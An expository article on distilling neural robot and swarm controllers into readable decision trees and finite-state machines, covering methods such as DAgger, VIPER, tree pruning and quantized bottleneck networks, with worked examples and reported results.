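# Extracting finite-state machines and decision trees from neural robot controllers

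## Neural controllers and their readable surrogates

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In many recent robots it is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with constants learned in training. People cannot tell by reading these constants what the robot will do in a given situation. One response is extraction, in which an engineer records what the trained network does in many situations and fits a small, readable model to the record, usually a decision tree or a finite-state machine. People can read this model, called the surrogate, and software can search it exhaustively for unsafe behaviour.

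Demand for readable surrogates comes mostly from applications where someone has to show in advance that the robots can be trusted. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) cite drone swarms and autonomous vehicle fleets, which need formal safety guarantees for deployment that neural controllers lack. Readability also matters in research on swarms that fight other swarms, which has military uses. In *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider readability the main advantage of older rule-based controllers, but these tend to jitter or deadlock when the situation changes fast.

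### What a controller computes

A controller works in discrete time steps. At each step the robot reads its sensors, the controller computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the world changes a little before the next reading. The readings at one step form the observation. A policy is any rule that assigns actions to observations, whether it is a network, a tree or hand-written code.

An observation usually contains far less than the full state of the world. In Farooq and Iqbal's simulation, drones search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. Each drone gets 14 numbers describing its own position and velocity, any target within two cells, and how many neighbours it has. It also gets short messages from drones within range. It picks one of five actions: stay, or move one cell in one of four directions.

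A smaller, hypothetical robot illustrates the ideas. It senses the distance *d* to its target, the gap *g* to its nearest neighbour, and the number *n* of neighbours within sensor range. It can wander, move toward the target, or turn away from the nearest neighbour, and lower-level software handles the steering.

A neural controller for this robot consists of nodes that each compute a weighted sum and squash it. In the version that den Toom (2019), in *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*, uses, a node fed by the three sensors outputs

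o = tanh(b + w₁d + w₂g + w₃n),

where the weights w and the offset b are the constants that training sets. With one such node per action, and the highest output winning, a patient reader could still work out what the robot does. Put a layer of eight nodes between the sensors and the actions and the controller has 59 constants, none of which stands for "too close". Den Toom's own robots had 24 sensor inputs.

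Setting a neural controller's weights by ordinary supervised training requires examples of the right action in realistic situations, and den Toom points out that nobody can collect realistic sensor data from a robot that does not work yet. Designers therefore turn to reinforcement learning or artificial evolution. In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the robot collects more of it. Farooq and Iqbal give their drones +10 for each captured target, +100 for capturing all of them, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step. The penalty for a collision is only a tenth of the reward for a target, and the reward scheme does not strictly forbid any behaviour, which is one reason to check the trained controller separately.

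Artificial evolution starts from a population of networks with random weights. The algorithm runs each network on the task, scores it, keeps the best scorers, recombines pairs of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Evolution and reinforcement learning can overlap. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), for example, uses evolutionary search to train camera-based swarm controllers inside a reinforcement-learning setup. The choice between them hardly matters for extraction, because the method in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) needs only the finished network, however it was trained.

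A reactive controller computes its action from the current observation alone, so identical readings always produce the same action. A recurrent network also carries a hidden state, a list of real numbers that it updates at every step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018), the network reduces the observation to features fₜ, outputs an action aₜ = π(hₜ) from its hidden state hₜ, and computes the next hidden state hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ). The hidden state may encode something useful, such as how long ago the robot last saw its target, but a controller with memory does not necessarily rely on it. Some of the recurrent networks that Koul and colleagues trained on Atari video games turned out to be purely reactive, while others made no meaningful use of their observations and in effect played a fixed sequence of actions.

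### The example robot as a tree and as a machine

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests on sensed quantities that ends in an action. The end points are its leaves. Here is a tree with three leaves for the example robot:

```
Is g below 1 m?
    yes: turn away from the nearest neighbour
    no:  Is d below 5 m?
             yes: move toward the target
             no:  wander
```

Every possible combination of readings leads to exactly one leaf, so a reader can answer questions about the robot by inspecting the tree. The robot never advances on the target with a neighbour less than a metre away, because the first test handles that case. Crowding affects the robot only through the nearest neighbour, since *n* is not in the tree. Answering the same questions about the 59-constant network requires a search over all combinations of readings.

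A finite-state machine is a controller with a fixed list of internal states, an action for each, and rules for moving between them. A machine with two states for the same robot could look like this:

| State | Action | Rule for leaving the state |
|---|---|---|
| search | wander | go to approach if d is below 5 m and n is below 4 |
| approach | move toward the target | go to search if d is above 8 m or n is 4 or more |

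Suppose the target is 6 m away and two neighbours are in range. A robot in the search state keeps wandering, while a robot in the approach state keeps approaching. A decision tree that receives only the three current readings cannot reproduce this behaviour, because the same readings must produce two different actions. A tree that also receives past readings can reproduce it. The state machine's only memory is its current state, which here takes one bit.

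This is a Moore machine, because the state alone determines the action. In a Mealy machine, the action depends on both the state and the current input. The machine in the table never uses *g*. To make it avoid collisions, a designer would have to add a third state or switch to the Mealy form and let the robot turn away from close neighbours in either state.

Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines recurrent networks and finite-state machines with the same six parts: inputs, outputs, states, a rule for the next state, a rule for the output, and a starting state. The network's inputs, outputs and states are vectors of real numbers, while the machine's come from finite lists. Extracting a machine from a recurrent network therefore means finding a short list of states that can replace the network's continuous range of hidden states, and whether such a list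 exists depends on the network.

A "readable" surrogate can still be too large for a person to read in full. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal extract for their drones test much the same things as the example (most often the distance to the nearest target, then the number of neighbours in communication range), but each has about 1,800 internal nodes. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors pull out subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues that even five splits force a reader to trace the tree path by path. Software can still read a large tree. A model checker, a program that proves properties of a finite model by going through all its possible behaviours, can process thousands of threshold tests.

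### Why train a network first

The obvious way to get a readable controller is to design one directly, without using a neural network. Engineers have long done this by hand. *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (2025) describes state machines as widely used in swarm robotics for their reliability and simplicity, although they require extensive manual tuning. An optimiser can do part of this work. In the modular approach that *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compares with evolved networks, the algorithm selects ready-made behaviours, tunes them and assembles them into a state machine.

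Den Toom went further and evolved whole state machines, including the behaviour inside each state. On two simulated tasks, the machines performed as well as evolved networks. But in two of his three variants they rarely changed state and did nearly everything in one, so the readable structure contributed little. He suspected that a new transition can change a robot's behaviour completely, so that similar machines score very differently and evolution cannot improve them gradually. When he replaced the threshold rules with a small network that picks the next state, the states began to complement one another. *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* similarly keeps the states and uses a neural network to learn when to switch between them. Both designs are easier to train, but their switching is again controlled by a network rather than by readable rules.

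The main case for training a network first and extracting a tree or state machine afterwards is that networks are easier to train. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) argues that this is why networks do better, not that they can represent more. Trees can represent very complicated policies, but good ones are hard to find directly. In the paper's trials, the existing method for learning trees by reinforcement did not scale even to balancing a pole on a cart. Koul and colleagues likewise failed to train good finite-state machines from scratch for Atari games, which ordinary recurrent networks learned relatively easily. A trained network can supply what direct training lacks, which is an action for any situation it is given.

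The evidence shows only that particular methods for direct training failed on particular problems, and den Toom's two tasks suggest that training a network first may have no advantage on simple ones. Another, more mundane reason for extraction is that the network often already exists and somebody wants to know what it does.

### Describing the network or replacing it

An engineer can use a surrogate in two quite different ways. One is to leave the network in control and use the surrogate to describe it. Jacobsson treats the extracted machine as a proxy from which one can derive statements about the network and then test them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distils an agent's policy into a tree that represents its behaviour and can support explanations. Farooq and Iqbal run a model checker on the trees while the networks continue to fly the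 simulated drones, and they acknowledge that the trees they verify are abstractions of the networks.

The surrogate can also replace the network as the controller. Bastani and colleagues extract a tree that plays a toy version of the video game Pong in the network's place, so their proof that the tree never loses applies directly to the controller in use. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turn extracted trees into short Python programs of if-else statements, which an expert can read, correct by hand and run instead of the network. The programs take about 79 microseconds per decision, compared with 466 for the networks.

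The consequences of an imperfect copy depend on whether the tree replaces the network or only describes it. If the tree replaces the network, a disagreement between them is harmless in itself and may even be an improvement, as long as the tree can still control the robot. The programs of Kohler and colleagues matched their networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but could not control two others, the legged Walker2d and Hopper. If the network stays in control, the description is false wherever the two disagree. The robot may turn left where the tree turns right, and a proof that relied on the right turn no longer applies to that robot. The accuracy of the copy therefore matters most when a designer keeps the network because replacing it would lose too much performance.

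### One robot's rule and the behaviour of a group

In a robot swarm, even a perfect copy of one robot's controller does not fully explain the group's behaviour. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) write in *Designing robot swarms* that collective behaviour emerges from interactions among the robots and between the robots and their environment. They describe finding individual rules that produce a given group behaviour as a puzzle that can take considerable effort even in a closed laboratory setting.

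Predicting the group's behaviour from the rule is no easier. If twenty robots run the three-leaf tree around one target, each heads for the target once it is within 5 m. Near the target they come within a metre of one another, turn away, find the space clear, and head back in. They may end up taking turns, or they may form a ring that no robot can cross, even though each robot follows the tree's two tests correctly. The outcome depends on how many robots there are, how sharply they turn and how much room they have, none of which is in the tree.

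This happens because the robots sense only locally. Each robot observes *d*, *g* and *n* rather than the jam itself, and two of those three readings depend on what the other robots have just done. Predicting the group requires following the joint state, which is the positions, velocities and memories of all the robots together, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. If one robot can be in 100 situations, five robots can be in ten billion combinations. An engineer who checks a surrogate on observations from a single robot, or from a well-spaced group, may never have tested it on the readings that a jam produces.

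If a neural network stays in control of a swarm, we need to know how faithfully the surrogate reproduces the network's choices, including in situations that arise only in a group. We also need to know what a model checker's proof that the surrogate is safe establishes about the network.

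## Distilling a controller into a decision tree

The simplest way to get a tree is to record the network's decisions while it runs the robot and fit a tree to them. Most researchers use CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from 1984. CART begins with all the records in one group. It tries every sensor with every threshold and keeps the test that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of records with action k, so a group in which every record has the same action scores 0. CART then splits the two resulting groups the same way until the tree reaches a size limit, and each leaf gets the most common action among its records. Because CART picks one test at a time and never revises earlier ones, the tree may be far from the best one of its size.

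To build a decision tree for each drone, Farooq and Iqbal record 100,000 of its decisions over 1,000 episodes and look for the tree that disagrees with the fewest of them. When they raise the depth limit from 15 to 20 tests, each tree more than doubles in size, to about 4,200 internal nodes.

### Why recorded runs are not enough

A record of the network's runs contains only the situations the network gets into. Suppose the example robot's network keeps its distance so well that no neighbour ever comes within a metre. A tree can then fit the record perfectly without testing the gap *g*. Once the tree is in control, a small difference in steering may bring the robot within 60 cm of a neighbour. The tree still outputs an action there, but the record has no examples to show whether that action is right, and a wrong one takes the robot even further from the recorded situations.

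*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains how fast the tree's mistakes can accumulate. Let ε be the disagreement rate, the share of decisions on which the tree and network choose different actions, measured while the network is in control. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the tree would make Hε mistakes on average in an episode of H steps. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later decision wrong. The first mistake can come at any step, so on average it spoils about half the episode, and the expected number of mistakes is roughly H²ε/2. The paper's bound is H²ε, and on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the episode length. For a 200-step episode and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the tree would average 0.2 mistakes if they had no later effect, while the paper's bound allows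 up to 40.

Recording more runs of the same kind does not help much. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, a human steered a kart around a floating track in a video game, and a simple linear controller learned from the recorded steering. The controller kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well away, and its imitator often got stuck against them.

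*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves the stronger result that, on some tasks, imitators that choose their actions from estimated values fall short of the expert even with infinitely many recordings. This doesn't happen if the expert's own runs cover the possible situations well enough, but a robot controller's runs can't be relied on to do so, because training teaches the controller to avoid bad situations.

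### Letting the tree drive

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, collects data in the situations that the imitator itself gets into. With a network as the expert and a tree as the imitator, it works like this:

1. Let the network drive for some episodes, record its decisions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree drive. For every situation it reaches, record the action that the network would have chosen there.
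3. Add the new records to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

In the kart game, each round added about one lap of driving, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off the track. Early rounds can be wasteful because a bad controller gets stuck and fills the record with copies of one situation, so DAgger can let the expert take some of the steps at first. In the Mario game, stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average when the expert's share of the steps halved with each round, compared with 2,980 without this help.

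DAgger suits network extraction particularly well because a network can label thousands of situations in seconds, whereas a human expert has to label them by hand. The drawback is that DAgger puts an unfinished tree in control, which in practice requires a simulator.

The evidence for step 2 is good. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On both classic control tasks and simulated robots, policies fitted only to the expert's own runs earned clearly less reward than policies trained with DAgger.

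### Weighting by what a mistake costs

DAgger gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the robot wanders for a moment too long or drives into its neighbour. VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), by Bastani and colleagues, keeps DAgger's loop but gives more weight to situations where a mistake could have serious consequences.

It gets the weights from the network's Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and the network controls it from then on. V(s) is the same total when the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a situation is

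w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

that is, the reward the robot would lose by taking the worst available action once. If all actions lead to much the same result, the weight is close to zero.

In each round, VIPER runs the current tree (or, in the first round, the network) for a fixed number of episodes, labels the situations encountered with the network's actions, and adds them to the collection. It then samples a new training set from the whole collection, picking each record with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a tree with CART. On average, this sampling has the same effect as multiplying each record's error by its weight, and it lets VIPER use CART unchanged. At the end, VIPER returns the tree that scored best in validation.

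Some training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability but has no Q-values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. A situation then has a high weight if there is at least one action the network almost never takes there, so the network's confidence serves as a proxy for how much the choice of action matters. Other methods have since built on VIPER, including versions for several agents such as the one in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025).

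### One round on the example robot

In this example of VIPER with invented numbers, the network controls the robot in round one and produces 100 records, 70 with the target far away and 30 with it near. None of them has a neighbour close by. CART fits the records perfectly with a single test on the distance to the target, *d*. The robot moves toward the target if *d* is below 5 m and wanders otherwise.

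In round two this tree drives. Since it ignores neighbours, 20 of its 100 new records have a neighbour 0.6 m away, and the network labels all of these "turn away". The collection now looks like this:

| Situation | Records | Network's action | Q (wander) | Q (toward target) | Q (turn away) | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| target far, neighbours far | 120 | wander | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 120 |
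| target near, neighbours far | 60 | toward target | 10 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 180 |
| target near, neighbour close | 12 | turn away | 4 | −11 | 9 | 20 | 240 |
| target far, neighbour close | 8 | turn away | 2 | −2 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

If the tree can have only one test, the best one without weights is still the distance to the target, which gets 20 of the 200 records wrong. A test on the gap would get 60 wrong. The new tree is therefore the same as the old one, and the robot keeps driving into its neighbours.

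With weights, the close encounters make up 52% of the resampled training set, although they are only 10% of the records. CART now tests the gap: turn away if *g* is below 1 m, otherwise move toward the target. This tree disagrees with the network on 120 records, because it never wanders, but each of those mistakes costs one point of reward. Going by the Q-values, its mistakes cost 120 points in total, against 288 for the tree that disagreed on only 20. (Bastani and colleagues construct a task with the same feature, in which the policy that agrees more often earns less.)

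If the tree may have a second test, VIPER tests the distance to the target and produces the three-leaf tree from the introduction, which gets all 200 records right. The unweighted method uses its second test on close neighbours when the target is near, so its tree still wanders in the 8 cases where the target is far. It needs a third test to match VIPER's accuracy.

VIPER's weights are crude in one respect, because they are always based on the loss from the worst action. When the target is near and a neighbour is close, wandering would lose 5 points rather than 20, but VIPER gives the record a weight of 20 whichever wrong action the tree picks.

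### The performance bounds, and why trees fall outside them

Both algorithms come with a theorem about the shortfall, the difference between the network's expected reward per episode and the imitator's. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

DAgger: shortfall ≤ u·H·ε + a small term,

VIPER: shortfall ≤ H·L + a small term.

Here ε is the lowest average disagreement that any permitted policy achieves on the collected situations. L is the same minimum with each disagreement multiplied by its weight. The factor u is the largest loss in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the network takes over immediately afterwards. The small terms hardly grow with the horizon.

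Suppose a tree has to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps, earning one point per step, and disagrees with the controller on 1% of steps. If a single wrong push can drop the pole, u is about 200, and DAgger's bound on the shortfall is 400 points, twice the total available. VIPER's bound depends on where the disagreements happen. If they all happen while the pole is steady and a wrong push loses at most one point, L is 0.01 and the bound is 2 points. If they all happen when the pole is about to fall, L is 2 and the bound is again 400 points.

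Neither theorem applies to CART trees. Both require a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, and such learners are known for convex losses, which curve smoothly toward one minimum. A tree's loss jumps whenever a threshold passes a record. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic. Practice also departs from VIPER's theorem in the number of rounds. The theorem requires a number that grows with the square of the horizon, which is tens of thousands for a 200-step task if we ignore constants. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for the video game Pong.

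One part of the theory does hold for trees. For any policy, the shortfall equals H times the average of V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the policy's own action and the average is over situations the policy itself reaches. Running a finished tree therefore shows how much reward it loses, while its accuracy on the network's recordings can be misleading.

### How well VIPER's trees perform

Bastani and colleagues report these results, with size counted in nodes (tests plus leaves):

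| Task | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards in the table are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, the network takes the screen as input, while the tree takes a short list of positions and velocities. The trees that balance the pole and play toy Pong are small enough to print on a page. HalfCheetah is the only robot in the table with several joints, and its tree is far too big to read.

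The main argument for the weighting is that it makes trees smaller. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce this in their 2024 work on tree programs. In their version of Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of equal size did about equally well. They suggest several possible reasons: their network had no reliable Q-values, their trees could use more complex tests, and they limited the number of leaves rather than the depth. The first seems plausible to me as a warning about the method in general, because the weights can only be as good as the Q-values they are computed from. The case for weighting is much weaker than the case for letting the tree choose the actions while training data is collected.

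Distilled policies generally do worse on harder tasks. In the 2025 comparison of 40,000 policies, Kohler and colleagues found that distilled policies almost always matched their networks on classic control tasks, but on average performed worse than them on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best imitation method for each group.

### What makes a tree large

Each test in a standard tree compares one sensor reading with one threshold, so all the tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes. Suppose the example robot's network tells it to approach the target whenever the distance to the target, *d*, is smaller than the distance to the closest neighbour, *g*. This boundary is diagonal, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. If both distances are spread evenly from 0 to 10 m, a regular staircase with 25 steps takes 49 tests and still gets 1% of the readings wrong.

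An oblique tree, which can test combinations of readings, needs only one test here, whether *d* − *g* is below zero. Kohler and colleagues obtain such trees by giving CART the difference between every pair of inputs as an extra input. These differences were essential in their Atari experiments, where ordinary trees did not come close to the networks' scores even with many nodes. Bastani and colleagues' perfect Pong tree is an ordinary one, but its inputs already included velocities, which are differences between successive positions. A designer who knows which combinations matter can therefore supply them in advance.

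The number of extra inputs grows with the square of the number of sensors, so they take a lot of memory. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory on some games until they removed inputs that never change. In Seaquest, this cut the number of inputs from 172 to 54.

Continuous actions, such as motor torques, cause a different problem. A leaf normally holds one fixed action, so the tree replaces a smooth response with a series of jumps and needs many leaves to keep the jumps small. VIPER's weight is also harder to compute, because it depends on the worst action, which must now be found among infinitely many. Kohler and colleagues use unweighted DAgger in this case.

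A rough approximation of the network is sometimes enough. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree of depth 7 (at most 128 leaves) that replaces a network's continuous torque with a few discrete values in a balancing task. The main test was whether the tree could keep the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, and agreement with the network's torque was secondary. That test suits a tree meant to replace the network rather than describe it.

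### Better trees of the same size

VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compute the best small tree directly, without imitating another controller. They write the task as an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the tests in the tree, the actions in its leaves, and how often the robot takes each action in each state. The constraints require the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it (with an adjustment for starting states and discounting) and to take only the action the tree assigns. A solver searches for the tree with the highest reward, and given enough time it can prove that no better tree of that size exists.

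Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 small tasks, with at most seven tests per tree and two hours of computing time. They gave VIPER an optimal policy to imitate, with exact Q-values, so its results were not due to a poor teacher. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. The directly optimised trees scored higher than VIPER's on eight tasks, the same on three and lower on two. The gap was widest on tasks such as a 12 by 12 grid of slippery ice with holes, where VIPER scored 0.19 and the optimised tree 0.68.

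On the ice, VIPER's tree used some of its leaves for the right-hand side of the grid, where the optimal policy often goes but the small tree never does. That left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the tree's actual route. This is probably partly because VIPER keeps all its old records, including those from the optimal policy's runs. Imitation does not explain every failure, though. VIPER scored 0.34 against a perfect 1.00 on a task built around the exclusive-or function, where a single test gives almost no information. Greedy algorithms like CART are known to struggle with this function, whoever provides the labels.

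*SPOT* (2025) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the best readable policy and a copy of the best unreadable one, and recommends optimising the tree for reward. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes imitation as an ineffective use of a small tree's capacity.

These criticisms matter if the tree will control the robot. If the network stays in control, a tree optimised for reward is no use as a surrogate, because it may reach the same goals by entirely different actions. The leaves that VIPER "wasted" on the right-hand side of the ice describe places that the policy it imitated visits.

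Direct optimisation also requires the exact probability of every transition, while VIPER needs only a simulator. The solver proved its tree optimal within two hours on 7 of the 13 tasks. On the largest task, noughts and crosses with 2,424 states, it reached only 0.43 against VIPER's 0.80. Even a few robots have far more joint states than that.

### Pruning a finished tree

Another option is to distil a large tree and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The method runs the tree, counts how often the robot's decisions pass through each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes, and measures the reward again. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the batch, halves it and tries removing each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that matter. It also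 merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which doesn't change the robot's behaviour. A reader interested in a single decision needs only one path through a tree, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses a language model to turn that path into a written explanation.

One setting limits how much reward each cut may lose, and another sets a floor for the whole process. For example, if a tree earns 200 points, a 5% limit per cut and an 80% floor mean that the first cut must leave at least 190 points. Later cuts may each lose another 10, but the reward may never fall below 160.

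On a continuous-control version of the game LunarLander, the full tree with 1,024 leaves earned 236.5 points, about 90% of the network's reward. A version with 32 leaves earned 206.4, or 78%, but one with 116 leaves earned only 137.9. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each tree's score varies widely from episode to episode (by 91 to 164 points either way). The highest-scoring tree in a long series may therefore owe part of its score to chance.

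Pruning cannot repair a poor starting tree. With 1,024 leaves, the tree for the walking robot Walker2d earned 1,815 points to the network's 3,917, and the tree for HalfCheetah earned 5,023 to the network's 8,898. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves was too low for these tasks. But in a version of LunarLander with discrete actions, the tree outscored its network, 233 points to 149.

Pruning branches by visit count is risky because an emergency manoeuvre may be the least visited branch in the tree. Ringer and Tokic recognise that rarely visited nodes can be crucial, and they use the check on reward to protect them. But the check protects only against emergencies that occur in the test runs and lower the reward noticeably.

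### Regions with a formula each

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree's yes/no tests with reference points placed among the possible situations. Each situation belongs to its nearest reference point, which divides the situations into regions called Voronoi cells. Within a cell, the action is a linear formula of the sensor readings, so it can vary smoothly, as a motor torque should.

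The method starts with one region and one formula, fitted to 100 episodes of the network's decisions. It then finds situations that are far from their reference point and in which the formula's action has a low Q-value. The Q-values come from the critic, a second network that learned to estimate them during training. The method groups these situations into clusters, puts a new reference point at the centre of each, and refits the formulas. Repeating these steps adds more regions in places where one formula is not good enough.

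For comparison, Deproost and colleagues also ran a version that places new points at random. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Network's reward | Reward, critic-guided | Regions | Reward, random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (navigation) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
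| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly reduces the number of regions needed. On the three easier tasks, random placement earned about the same reward but needed roughly two to three times as many regions. The critic also led to a clearly higher reward only on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, where both versions fell well short of the network.

VIPER uses Q-values to measure how much the choice of action matters, whereas this method uses the critic to find situations with low Q-values. These include situations where every action leads to a bad outcome, so the method can add regions there that don't help. The method also takes all its data from the network's own runs, so it has the problem that DAgger was designed to solve.

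The result is easy to read when there are few regions. In one MountainCar run, where a car must rock back and forth to leave a valley, three formulas were enough, and the one for the upper right slope amounted to "full force to the right". The result is harder to read with more sensors, because a cell boundary depends on the distances to all the neighbouring reference points. For BipedalWalker, these distances are in 24 dimensions, and Deproost and colleagues concede that such boundaries may be too complex to give any insight.

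## Turning a controller with memory into a finite-state machine

A decision tree that uses only the current readings cannot copy a controller that uses memory. For example, the action of the two-state machine from the introduction depends on its state when the robot is between 5 and 8 m from the target. If a network behaves the same way and searches half the time at those distances, such a tree can match at most half of its decisions there. Adding the last ten readings helps, but the tree still fails once the robot has spent more than ten steps in that band, because those readings no longer show how the robot got there.

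To extract a finite-state machine, an engineer needs a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation. Each row has an action, and each cell holds the next state. But the network's hidden state, and usually its observations, may never take the same values twice, so the engineer has to sort both into a finite number of classes. If the observations already come from a short list, only the hidden states need sorting. Continuous actions such as motor torques also need sorting, because each state of a Moore machine like this one has one fixed action.

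### Clustering the hidden states

Researchers began extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, mostly from networks trained to recognise formal languages, such as all strings of zeros and ones without three zeros in a row. In the usual procedure, as Koul and colleagues summarise it, a grid or a clustering algorithm divides the network's hidden states into groups, and each group becomes a state of the machine. The researcher records which group follows which after each input, then minimises the machine by merging states that behave alike.

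Two hidden states in the same cluster can lead to different clusters after the same input, which puts two entries in one cell of the transition table. Finer clusters reduce these conflicts but add states. Kolen objected that the resulting machine may reflect the choice of clusters as much as the network. Some later methods avoid clustering and learn the machine by querying the network. Koul and colleagues object that the older methods produce a machine separate from the network, so the usual training tools cannot fine-tune it.

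### Quantized bottlenecks

Koul and colleagues make the network itself discrete. They use autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Their version, the quantized bottleneck network, computes

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

The encoder E turns the input x into B numbers between −1 and 1, the quantize step rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder D rebuilds the input from the rounded numbers. There are 3^B possible combinations of rounded numbers, or codes, which is 81 for B = 4 and about 3 × 10³⁰ for B = 64, the size used in some of the Atari experiments. Only codes that occur while the network runs become states, and there are far fewer of those.

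Rounding causes two difficulties in training. A small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the algorithm cannot tell which way to adjust the weight. Koul and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments. The other difficulty is that the usual squashing function, tanh, is steep around zero, so units seldom settle on the middle value. The replacement is

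φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat at zero. An input of 0.5 gives 0.24 instead of tanh's 0.46.

The extraction itself goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its observation features and hidden states. For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues let the network play normally for a random number of steps and then added random actions, with a probability of 30% per step, to get more varied data.
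2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states.
3. Insert both into the network. The features now pass through the first autoencoder, and the hidden state passes through the second on its way to the next time step.
4. If the autoencoders' errors have damaged performance, fine-tune the modified network on the original network's recorded runs. Koul and colleagues found it more stable to match the probabilities that the original gives to all the actions than to match only the action it chose.
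5. Run the modified network and record each hidden code, the observation code that follows, the next hidden code and the action. With p different hidden codes and q different observation codes, this gives a table of p rows and q columns.
6. Minimise the table with an algorithm from 1959, and merge observations that have the same effect in every state.

After step 3, the modified network is already a finite-state machine, although neural layers still compute its transitions. The table describes this modified network, which is only "nearly equivalent" to the original.

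### A table for the example robot

Suppose the example robot's hidden state goes through a bottleneck with two units. Nine codes are possible, and four of them occur. The observation bottleneck also produces four codes, which an engineer identifies as near (*d* below 5 m), middle (5 to 8 m), far (above 8 m) and crowded (four or more neighbours at any distance). The recorded transitions, invented for this example, are:

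| State | Code | Action | near | middle | far | crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | wander | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | wander | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | toward target | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | toward target | 4 | 4 | 1 | not recorded |

Minimisation first groups states that have the same action, so 1 goes with 2 and 3 goes with 4. It then checks that the states in a group move to the same group after every observation. States 1 and 2 pass, because near takes both of them to the approaching group and everything else keeps both in the wandering group. States 3 and 4 agree on near, middle and far. The last cell for state 4 is blank, so nothing in the table contradicts the merger. The far and crowded columns now have the same effect everywhere, and they merge as well:

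| State | Action | near | middle | far or crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | wander | approach | search | search |
| approach | toward target | approach | approach | search |

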